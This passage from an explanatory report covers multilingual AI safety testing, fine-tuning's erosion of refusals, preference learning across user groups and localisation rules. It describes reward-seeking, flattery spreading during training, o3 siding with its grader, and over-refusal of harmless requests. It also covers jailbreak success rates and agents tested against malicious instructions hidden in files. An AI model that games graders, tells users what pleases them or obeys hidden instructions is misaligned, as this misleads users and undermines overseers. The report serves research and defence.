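These models are much smaller than the leading ones. The researchers ran a smaller experiment on Llama 3.1 8B and on Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion weights, using gentle training in English and Hindi. Compliance fell in the Qwen models and rose in Llama when tested in English, so harmless fine-tuning can affect models of this size too. But Llama's compliance in English rose more after English training than after Hindi training, the reverse of the smaller Llama's pattern. The study provides no evidence about models with hundreds of billions of weights, which may resist such changes better or may fail differently.

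The automated judge is another source of error because it read most non-English replies in English translation. Reviewers found that the translations kept the meaning of at least 91% of sampled replies in six languages, but only 74% in Irish and Tagalog. Hawkins and colleagues argue that a judge can usually recognise compliance even in an imperfect translation. This is plausible for a page of instructions, but less so for a reply that mixes a warning with partial help.

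Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, compared a different AI judge with human reviewers in ten languages. The two disagreed on 18.9% of replies in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and more than 5% in four other languages. In the most common kind of disagreement, a reply opened with a warning and then gave harmful information, and the AI judge accepted it because of the warning. If the judge in the Oxford-led study made similar mistakes, they could explain changes of a few percentage points but hardly Gemma's rise from 18% to 60% in Portuguese.

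### Official tests across languages

Vij and colleagues' comparison was part of a 2025 exercise that Singapore's AI safety institute led with government bodies from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. The participants tested two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, with requests involving violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules). They contributed more than 6,000 newly translated prompts.

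Human reviewers found 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable on average and 73.7% of the other's. The report doesn't identify which model got which score. Results in other languages were generally a little worse than in English, but within about 10 to 15%. Jailbreaks were the weakest area, and for at least one model only about half the replies to them were acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

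English wasn't always the safest language. On privacy, one model scored about 8% higher in its best other language than in English, and the other model scored about 14% higher. The choice of model could matter more than the language, since the two models' scores in Kiswahili differed by up to 31 points. Each figure comes from a single run, usually with few reviewers, so small gaps between languages are weak evidence of a real difference.

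Translation also changed what some prompts tested. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese replies by the laws and customs facing Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, and some requests meant to be malicious were not malicious in that setting. Kenya's institute reviewed the Kiswahili replies, but *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the institute neither chose the models nor defined the measures. A country in that position can report how a model performs on someone else's list of harms, which may omit harms that matter locally.

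In a separate exercise in Singapore, more than 350 people from nine Asian countries tried to get language models to produce stereotypes in regional languages, and succeeded over 1,000 times. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) reports that safeguards were weaker in regional languages than in English and that more attempts succeeded there. Comparing languages fairly requires knowing how many attempts were made in each, as well as how many succeeded.

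The institutes then tested agents, models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports results for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. An agent passed if, for example, it refused a criminal task, or did a harmless one while ignoring a malicious instruction hidden in a file. One model passed 46% of the tasks on average and the other 23%.

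English had an advantage for the first model but not the second, and no language was consistently safest. With 156 tasks per model and language, a pass rate of 46% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The pass rates also reflect skill as well as safety, because the test could count failing to carry out a harmless task as a failure even when nothing dangerous happened. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. The two AI judges disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of results, depending on the judge and language, which makes automated scoring much less reliable here than in the chat test.

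Both exercises examined models as their developers had released them, so they show how safety varies between languages before fine-tuning, but not how much of it fine-tuning removes. Official guidance doesn't yet cover this. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to check automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, but it doesn't cover tests of refusals or agents.

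### Reporting results by language

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, acknowledges in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English, and that when they do, it covers only a few widely used ones. Most safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. In February 2026, the signatories of the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments recognised the need for tests in under-represented languages.

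The forum recommends reporting results by language, type of harm and, where relevant, dialect or script, along with how often the raters disagreed. A single average could hide a weakness in one language, just as it can hide one in a group of patients. Each language also needs its own adequate sample, for the reasons given in the last section, so a thorough test in ten languages costs roughly ten times as much as one in English.

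The forum also advises testing the model separately from the finished product. Companies often add filters that block harmful requests or replies, and it is unclear whether weaker safety outside English comes from the model, the filters or both. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its published report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, describes them as two configurations of the same model with different levels of safeguards. A test of Fable in Hindi would measure the model's own refusals together with Fable's extra safeguards. Somebody who downloads and fine-tunes an open model may have no such filters.

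### Mixing in safety examples

The simplest remedy is to include some harmful requests with good refusals in the fine-tuning data. In the simplified example, training on these refusals helps keep the model sensitive to signs of harm. Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 ordinary instructions and added up to 1,000 safety examples. They compared random examples with a set containing only refusals of harmful requests, spread evenly over the types of harm.

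An automated judge scored the replies to 700 harmful requests on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 4 (severely harmful). In a second test, the researchers measured how often requests designed to bypass the model's safeguards succeeded.

| Safety examples added | Harm score, random | Harm score, selected | Attacks that succeeded, random | Attacks that succeeded, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 | about 58% | about 58% |
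| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 51% | 47% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27% | 20% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14% | 12% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 9% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7% | 6% |

A few hundred examples removed most of the harm. Careful selection mattered most when there were few examples, and by 500 the difference between the two methods was within the margin of error. The paper's summary reports that one version of the method reduced harm by 41% with 0.05% extra data, but its detailed results show that reduction with 100 examples, which is 0.5% of 20,000.

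Adding more safety examples also made the model refuse more harmless requests, while each addition improved safety less. Pham and colleagues tested for these refusals with questions that only sound dangerous, such as how to "kill" (stop) a Python process. A model can learn to refuse whenever it sees a word like "kill", which keeps its harm score low but leaves ordinary questions unanswered. Developers therefore have to choose the number of examples by testing for both harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests.

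The main experiment may overstate how well the added examples preserve existing refusals. Pham and colleagues call the model Llama 2 7B, the name of the version without safety training, so the examples may have taught it to refuse for the first time. They also tried the method on models that had been through post-training, which is better evidence for developers who start from a finished chatbot. With Llama 3 Instruct, increasing the number of random examples from 50 to 100 lowered the harm score from 1.28 to 0.83.

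### Constraining the update

Another approach is to limit what fine-tuning may change. A language model represents each piece of text internally as a long list of numbers, or a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers have found that a few directions in this space strongly influence whether the model refuses a request. Asif and Amiri argue that fine-tuning weakens refusals by moving the points for harmful requests away from the region that triggers refusal and by distorting that region.

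RefusalGuard leaves the original weights fixed and learns small edits to the internal representations. During training, it adds a penalty equal to the squared size of each edit's component along the refusal directions. For example, an edit that moves a representation 3 units along a refusal direction and 4 units in other directions has a penalty of 3² = 9. An edit that improves the new task just as much using only the other directions has no penalty, so training tends to produce that edit instead.

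Asif and Amiri report that models trained this way resisted attacks about as well as the original models and performed competitively on their new tasks. On Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, the method reduced successful attacks more than the alternatives they tried. Their main demonstration of how refusals break down used deliberately harmful training data, so it is weaker evidence about the effects of harmless data. The method also assumes that the important directions are known before training. If the directions estimated from English requests miss part of how a model detects harm in Hindi, the penalty would not protect that part.

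### Restoring refusals afterwards

A developer may discover the problem only after fine-tuning. More post-training can help, but it takes computing power and suitable examples. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) instead use the original model to repair the fine-tuned one. They identify a direction in the original model's internal activity that is associated with refusal, then adjust the fine-tuned model's weights to strengthen that direction. The adjustment acts mainly on the activity that harmful requests produce, so responses to harmless requests should be largely unaffected.

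In a preliminary test, Chhabra and colleagues applied a simpler version of their method to a Llama 2 chatbot that had been fine-tuned on medical data. The success rate of one automated attack fell from 31% to 4%. The success rate of another, which interferes with how the model chooses its words, fell from 18.4% to 10.8% in one setting but rose from 1.4% to 2.8% in another. Before the method was applied, the fine-tuned chatbot already refused every harmful request in the test without an attack. For the full method, they report substantially better safety and a negligible change in how often models refuse harmless requests.

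The experiments on these three remedies involved general instructions, mathematics, medicine, law and finance, not new languages. Safety examples are probably the easiest to adapt, since a developer can translate some of them and have native speakers write others. We don't know whether English examples alone would protect a model fine-tuned in Portuguese, and the Oxford-led results give reason to doubt that they would. A useful experiment would add the same number of safety examples in English, in Portuguese or in both, then measure harmful compliance and over-refusal in each language.

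### Agents and behaviour other than refusal

Nearly all of this evidence concerns whether a chatbot refuses a harmful request. A model can keep refusing and still become more biased, or give worse advice in one language than in another. Gulati and Raval looked at wider changes in behaviour, though they used harmful training data. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on racist answers to questions about photographs of faces, then tested it on unrelated topics.

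An AI judge scored the replies from 0 to 100, with higher scores for worse behaviour. The score was 71 on questions with pictures but 41 on questions with text alone, so a text-only test would have understated the damage, much as an English-only test can. The researchers deliberately kept the worst of three replies to each question, which makes the model look worse than its typical reply would. They then tried to repair the model by fine-tuning it on harmless answers or by adjusting its internal activity as it replied. Fine-tuning worked better, but neither method removed all of the bad behaviour.

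Agents still need to be tested before and after harmless fine-tuning in a new language. An agent that complies with a fraudulent request may send the money itself, whereas a chatbot produces text that a person still has to use. The low pass rates in the official test suggest that many agents have little safety margin to lose. They also make a loss of safety harder to measure, because an agent that becomes less capable in the new language may cause less harm just by failing to finish the task.

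## Serving different groups of users with one general model

A developer may use one language model for everybody even though many users differ from the people whose judgements shaped it. For example, American raters may have compared the answers used in post-training, while half the users live in India. The developer can leave the model unchanged, give some training data more weight, or let the model treat users differently.

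### Learning from preferences

Much of post-training relies on comparisons. A rater sees a prompt x and two answers, y₁ and y₂, and picks the better one. The usual statistical model of these choices, called Bradley–Terry, gives each answer a score r, the reward, and assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal rewards give each answer a 50% chance of being the rater's choice. A difference of 1.05 gives the better answer a 74% chance, and a difference of 2.2 gives it 90%. The training loss on one comparison is

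−ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where y_w is the answer the rater preferred and y_l is the other one.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first train a separate reward model on these comparisons. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and defines the reward through the language model's own probabilities:

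r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y, π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The full formula has another term, which cancels out because it is the same for both answers. Suppose β is 1, and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the other. The rewards then differ by ln 4, which implies an 80% chance that a rater chooses the preferred answer.

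DPO needs less memory than RLHF, but it learns only from the answers in the dataset. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) warns that it may generalise poorly when the comparisons cover too few situations. RLHF partly avoids this because its reward model can score new answers during training, but a reward model trained on American raters' judgements will still score them by American preferences.

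### Giving some comparisons more weight

The importance weights derived earlier for risk models also work for comparisons. With N comparisons, the weighted loss is

L = −(1/N) Σ w(x) ln σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

If only the mix of prompts has changed, each training example's weight depends only on its prompt. For example, a prompt about Indian tax law might get a weight of 10, and one about American tax law a weight of 0.1.

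The answers and the preferences can change too. Lodkaew, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Weighting for Aligning Language Models under Deployment Distribution Shift*, therefore give each comparison a weight based on the prompt, both answers and the rater's choice. Their method adapts the dynamic importance weighting described earlier for image models. It needs a small set of comparisons from the target population, and works as follows:

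1. Run the current model on the training comparisons and on the target ones.
2. Record either its loss on each comparison or the rewards it gives the two answers.
3. Estimate how much more common each training comparison's values are in the target set, and use that ratio as its weight.
4. Update the model with the weighted loss, and repeat.

They tested the weighted method in three settings. In the first, the training data mixed helpful but harmful answers with helpful and harmless ones, and the goal was a model that gave only the second kind. In the second, the data mixed science fiction with science. In the third, the data mixed preferences reflecting American and Indian culture, and the target was Indian culture. Across the experiments, the weighted method improved on ordinary DPO by about 4% in win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer. The gain was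 smaller in the cultural test, and performance fell as the shift became more severe.

The cultural result is the most relevant one here, and a smaller gain is to be expected. A science fiction prompt looks different from a science prompt, but an American and an Indian may answer the same question differently, so the method can identify useful comparisons only from the choices people made. Like any reweighting, it also can't supply Indian preferences that nobody collected.

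Estimating weights for text is also difficult because any method must first turn the text into numbers, which loses some of its content (*Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, 2026). A method that uses only the loss, for example, gives a comparison about wedding customs and one about cricket the same weight whenever their losses are equal.

Other methods are meant to prepare a model for preferences the developer hasn't observed. In *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) trained models against a range of preference distributions instead of one known target. This suits a developer who doesn't know where the model will be used, but a range wide enough to include every country would also include many preferences nobody holds. *Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution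 Shifts* (2025) instead addresses error from training answers written by language models. It uses classifiers to estimate how closely each training example matches what people prefer.

### Two groups that want opposite answers

Weights can't resolve a direct disagreement. Suppose 80% of users belong to one group and 20% to another. For a certain question, people in the larger group prefer answer A to answer B nine times in ten, and people in the smaller group prefer B nine times in ten. If the raters have the same mix, the share of comparisons that A wins is

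0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

To count the groups equally, the developer gives each majority comparison a weight of 0.625 and each minority comparison a weight of 2.5. A's share becomes

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.50

The pooled rewards describe neither group. The rewards for A and B differ by 1.05, whereas the true difference is 2.2 for the majority and −2.2 for the minority.

Further training can exaggerate the majority's lead. Under the RLHF objective, the odds that the trained model gives A are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^((r_A − r_B)/β). If the starting model gives each answer half the time, the trained model gives A 74% of the time with β = 1, 89% with β = 0.5, and practically always with β = 0.1. With equal weights, the two rewards are the same, so training doesn't change how often the model gives each answer. If its pretraining text came mostly from the majority's culture,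 equal weights could leave the minority no better off.

The next table shows how often users get the answer they prefer.

| What the model does | Majority | Minority | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone A | 90% | 10% | 74% |
| Picks A or B at random | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Gives A to the majority and B to the minority | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Only the approach in the last row serves both groups, and it requires information about the user. The disagreement between the groups is a conditional shift caused by a missing variable, like education in the Maryland employment model. If the inputs include the user's group, one model can learn both patterns.

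The model may have to guess the group, as the Arabic speech service had to guess the dialect. If it guesses correctly for a share a of each group, the proportion of users who get their preferred answer is

0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a

At a = 0.8 this is 74%, no better on average than giving everyone A. But the minority's figure rises from 10% to 74%, while the majority's falls from 90% to 74%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much the developer cares about the worst-off group.

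### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) prove in *MaxMin-RLHF* that a single reward model learns the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data, and that the resulting model must fall short for some groups. A group's minimum shortfall grows with how unusual its preferences are and with the share of the data that comes from other groups. In the two-group example, that share is 80% for the minority and 20% for the majority, so the minority's minimum shortfall is four times as large.

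Their impossibility result applies to a reward that can't distinguish the groups, so it doesn't rule out one general model that takes the user into account.

"MaxMin-RLHF" examines how one model can serve groups with different preferences, using film reviews written by GPT-2, a small early language model. Most of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews of any length, while a minority wanted short reviews of any tone. Ordinary RLHF produced very positive reviews without accounting for the minority's preference for short ones. The paper's method sorts the raters' comparisons into groups, without being told who belongs to which, and fits a reward model to each group. It then trains the language model to raise the lowest of the groups' average rewards.

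One general model can serve different groups well when their wishes are compatible. For example, if one group wants short reviews and another wants positive ones, a review can be both. If the groups want opposite answers and the model can't tell which group a user belongs to, it does best for the worst-off group by picking at random, which lowers the average from 74% to 50%.

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoid this trap by adding the user's group to the prompt. They then minimise the loss of whichever group has the highest:

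minimise over models: max over groups g of L_g

Training keeps a weight for each group and increases it whenever the group's loss is high. Suppose two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.3 and 0.9. If each update multiplies a group's weight by e raised to that group's loss, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, the new weights are 0.35 and 0.65.

In simulations with 300 comparisons, this approach did better for the worst-off group than ordinary training or fixed weights based on group size. Fixed weights helped when one group was merely smaller, but had no effect when the groups were the same size and had different preferences, because every comparison then had the same weight.

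Ramesh and colleagues also used real survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The data came from GlobalOpinionQA, which records the percentage of people in each country who chose each answer to questions on politics, religion, technology and other topics. Each country contributed between 309 and 712 questions. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 2B, a small open model, to prefer each country's most popular answer over another answer chosen at random.

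Over five runs, the robust method improved the results for the worst-off country and narrowed the gaps between countries. The two groups with the worst initial results received most of the extra weight. If the paper numbers its groups in the order it lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan, which both had more data than India or China. In that case, a shortage of comparisons would not explain their poor results, and giving more weight to countries with less data would have helped the wrong ones.

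But a group's loss can be high even when the model serves it well. If people in a group choose between two answers at random, no model can achieve an expected loss below ln 2, about 0.69. For a group that agrees nine times in ten, the minimum is 0.33. Worst-group training would keep adding weight to the first group even when nothing more could be learned about it. A developer can guard against this by comparing each group's loss with that of a model trained for that group alone, as with the anaemia models in Liberia.

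Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst-off group can reduce average performance, and they offer a setting to balance that group's performance against the average. They also say their method has little advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

### Separate adapters or a line about the user

A developer who wants to treat groups differently can train a separate reward model or adapter for each group, or keep one model and describe the user in its instructions. Instructions take almost no effort or compute to add, and anyone can change them, but they work only if the model already knows what the description implies. For example, "The user lives in Japan" helps with a question about table manners if the model has learned Japanese table manners. Otherwise, the model may guess.

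The five-country test gives some evidence that a label alone isn't enough for a small model. Gemma's prompt named the country, and the model had already been fine-tuned on each country's most popular answers, yet it was still noticeably worse at telling popular from unpopular answers for two of the groups. Training on comparisons improved this, with both ordinary and robust weights. Instructions may work much better for today's leading models, which encode far more information about other countries than a model with 2 billion parameters. The experiment leaves out the comparison developers would most like to see, between one labelled model and five separate adapters.

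Training for a country also leaves out disagreement within it. If 40% of people choose one answer, 35% a second and 25% a third, the method used with GlobalOpinionQA treats the first as the country's preference, although 60% chose a different answer. In the two-group example, one person in ten gets the wrong answer even when the model always identifies the group correctly. If users can say which kind of answer they want, the model doesn't need to identify their group.

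Separate adapters also become impractical as groups multiply. Dividing users by 50 countries, four age bands and two sexes gives 400 groups. At 1,000 comparisons per group, the developer would need 400,000, and the groups would still leave out religion, education and politics. Each adapter would also need its own safety tests, since even fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Adapters make most sense for a few large groups whose needs the general model can't meet, such as speakers of a language it writes badly.

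A wrong instruction affects one conversation, and the user may be able to correct it, whereas a badly trained adapter affects everyone who uses it, probably without their knowledge.

### What a local version may change

Giving each group what it prefers is sometimes the wrong goal. The developer can safely do so if A and B are a formal and an informal greeting. But if they are two accounts of who started a war, a model that gives each group the account it prefers will score 90% with both while misinforming at least one of them.

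OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that local versions of its models should speak local languages, obey local laws and reflect local norms. The company was testing a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that uses the country's curriculum. All versions must follow OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. Wherever they are used, the models may not enable severe harms such as terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance, or help to manipulate people or exclude them from civic life.

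For products that OpenAI offers directly to consumers, such as ChatGPT, the rules are stricter:

| Feature | What the rules allow |
|---|---|
| Language and tone | May change |
| Facts | Localisation "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented" |
| Safety-critical information | People must have easy access to it |
| Content left out because of local law | Each reply must say what type of information is missing and why, without revealing it |
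| Information added for a local version | The reply must identify it |

In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI also commits not to deliberately compromise objectivity in such products through system messages, which are the developer's hidden instructions to a model.

The rule about the balance of facts covers products offered directly to consumers, so it may not cover a version built for a government. On the day OpenAI published its localisation rules, the news site Semafor reported that the company was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology firm, on a version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates (Albergotti, 2026, *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*). According to the article, people familiar with the matter said this version would fit the country's language, political outlook and speech restrictions, and OpenAI officials said it was meant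 for government use. It would also be hard to adjust a model to a political outlook without changing which facts it presents.

An outsider could check the rule about facts by asking the local and global versions the same questions. Native speakers would list the factual claims in each reply and mark what was missing, added or contradicted. The check would allow differences in tone but not unexplained omissions. The questions should include disputed local topics, because two versions can agree on chemistry and still differ on an election.

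### How far the comparison with other models holds

Developers of a general language model, like those of clinical, credit and speech models, need to measure performance separately for each group. The Arabic dialect results suggest training a pooled model first and specialising it only where that brings a measurable gain.

A hospital eventually learns whether a patient had COVID-19, and a lender learns whether a borrower repaid, but a chatbot's developer usually doesn't learn whether advice to leave a job turned out well. A preference label records only what a rater liked at the time, not whether the advice was good. A reward model can therefore be perfectly calibrated, with raters choosing an answer as often as it predicts, and still give high scores to mistaken answers that raters like.

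User feedback has a gap like the one in lenders' repayment records, because developers don't hear from people who tried a chatbot, found it useless in their language and left. If these people come disproportionately from one group, the remaining feedback will make the model look better for that group than it is.

Differences in values also require a decision that differences in risk do not. If a disease is twice as common in one city, the model should predict twice the risk there. If most people in one country prefer answers that demean a minority, the developer has to decide whether to follow that preference, and more data can't settle the question. A worst-group method doesn't avoid the decision either, because someone must first choose the groups. Dividing users by country protects small countries but ignores minorities within large ones, while dividing them by religion protects a different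 set of people.

Finally, a credit model has one task, so its developers can list its inputs and check whether the source data cover them. People ask a general model about almost anything, and no set of comparisons covers every kind of request. Developers therefore can't verify that the condition for importance weighting holds across the whole product. They can verify it for a narrow use, such as helping students in one country with one curriculum, so the methods in this report's earlier cases are easier to apply to a specialised product than to a general assistant.

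### When varied training rewards a shortcut

Pooling also carries a risk for language models that it doesn't carry for credit scores. A language model trained with reinforcement learning can learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that, instead of learning to do each task as intended. This strategy, known as reward-seeking, works on every task that has a grader.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework to explain why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing power, favours strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking. As a rough calculation, if 10,000 training updates cover one task, all of them can reinforce a habit specific to that task. If they cover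 100 tasks equally, only 100 updates can reinforce each specific habit, but all 10,000 can still reinforce a general strategy. The general strategy may therefore become more common than the specific habits, even if the model rarely used it at first.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simplified mathematical model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied training has to be for reward-seeking to become dominant, but with enough variety this can happen even from a very low starting rate.

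A trait can also spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution. In a simple form, for small updates, it is

change in the trait's frequency ≈ η × Cov(trait, reward)

where η is the size of the update and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if answers with the trait tend to earn more. Suppose a model writes four answers. Two are flattering and both earn a reward of 1, while of the two plain ones, one earns 1 and the other 0. The covariance is 0.125, so flattery becomes more common even if the grader was judging only accuracy. In the paper's simulations, traits linked to reward spread, those linked to low reward declined, and a trait that no answer displayed couldn't change.

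A general model trained on comparisons from many countries could learn what is useful in each, or it could learn to detect the rater's background and use it to agree with the rater. Both strategies score 90% in the two-group example. They give different answers to questions of fact, where agreeing with the rater means telling people in different countries different things. Training data should therefore include such questions, with rewards for giving everyone the same facts.

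Evidence that varied training produces reward-seeking in practice is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI taught versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of training that their grader wanted one thing and another authority, such as users, wanted something else. Later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find it. The two models differ in many ways, including how they were trained, so the failed replication doesn't show which feature of o3's training mattered.

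Models can also learn good general strategies. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B on scenarios that rewarded traits such as truthfulness. The model improved in areas outside the training scenarios and on broader tests of alignment, and became harder to corrupt by asking it to play a harmful character. Results in other models were much weaker. Training on varied scenarios may therefore spread honesty as well as reward-seeking, depending on which the rewards favour.

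None of these experiments pooled preferences from different countries, so they don't show that pooling them makes a model seek reward, but they do give developers a reason to test for it. One test is to ask the same factual question many times, changing only what the prompt reveals about the user's nationality, religion or politics. The explanation and examples may reasonably vary, but if the facts change too, the model has learned to please its users instead of informing them.
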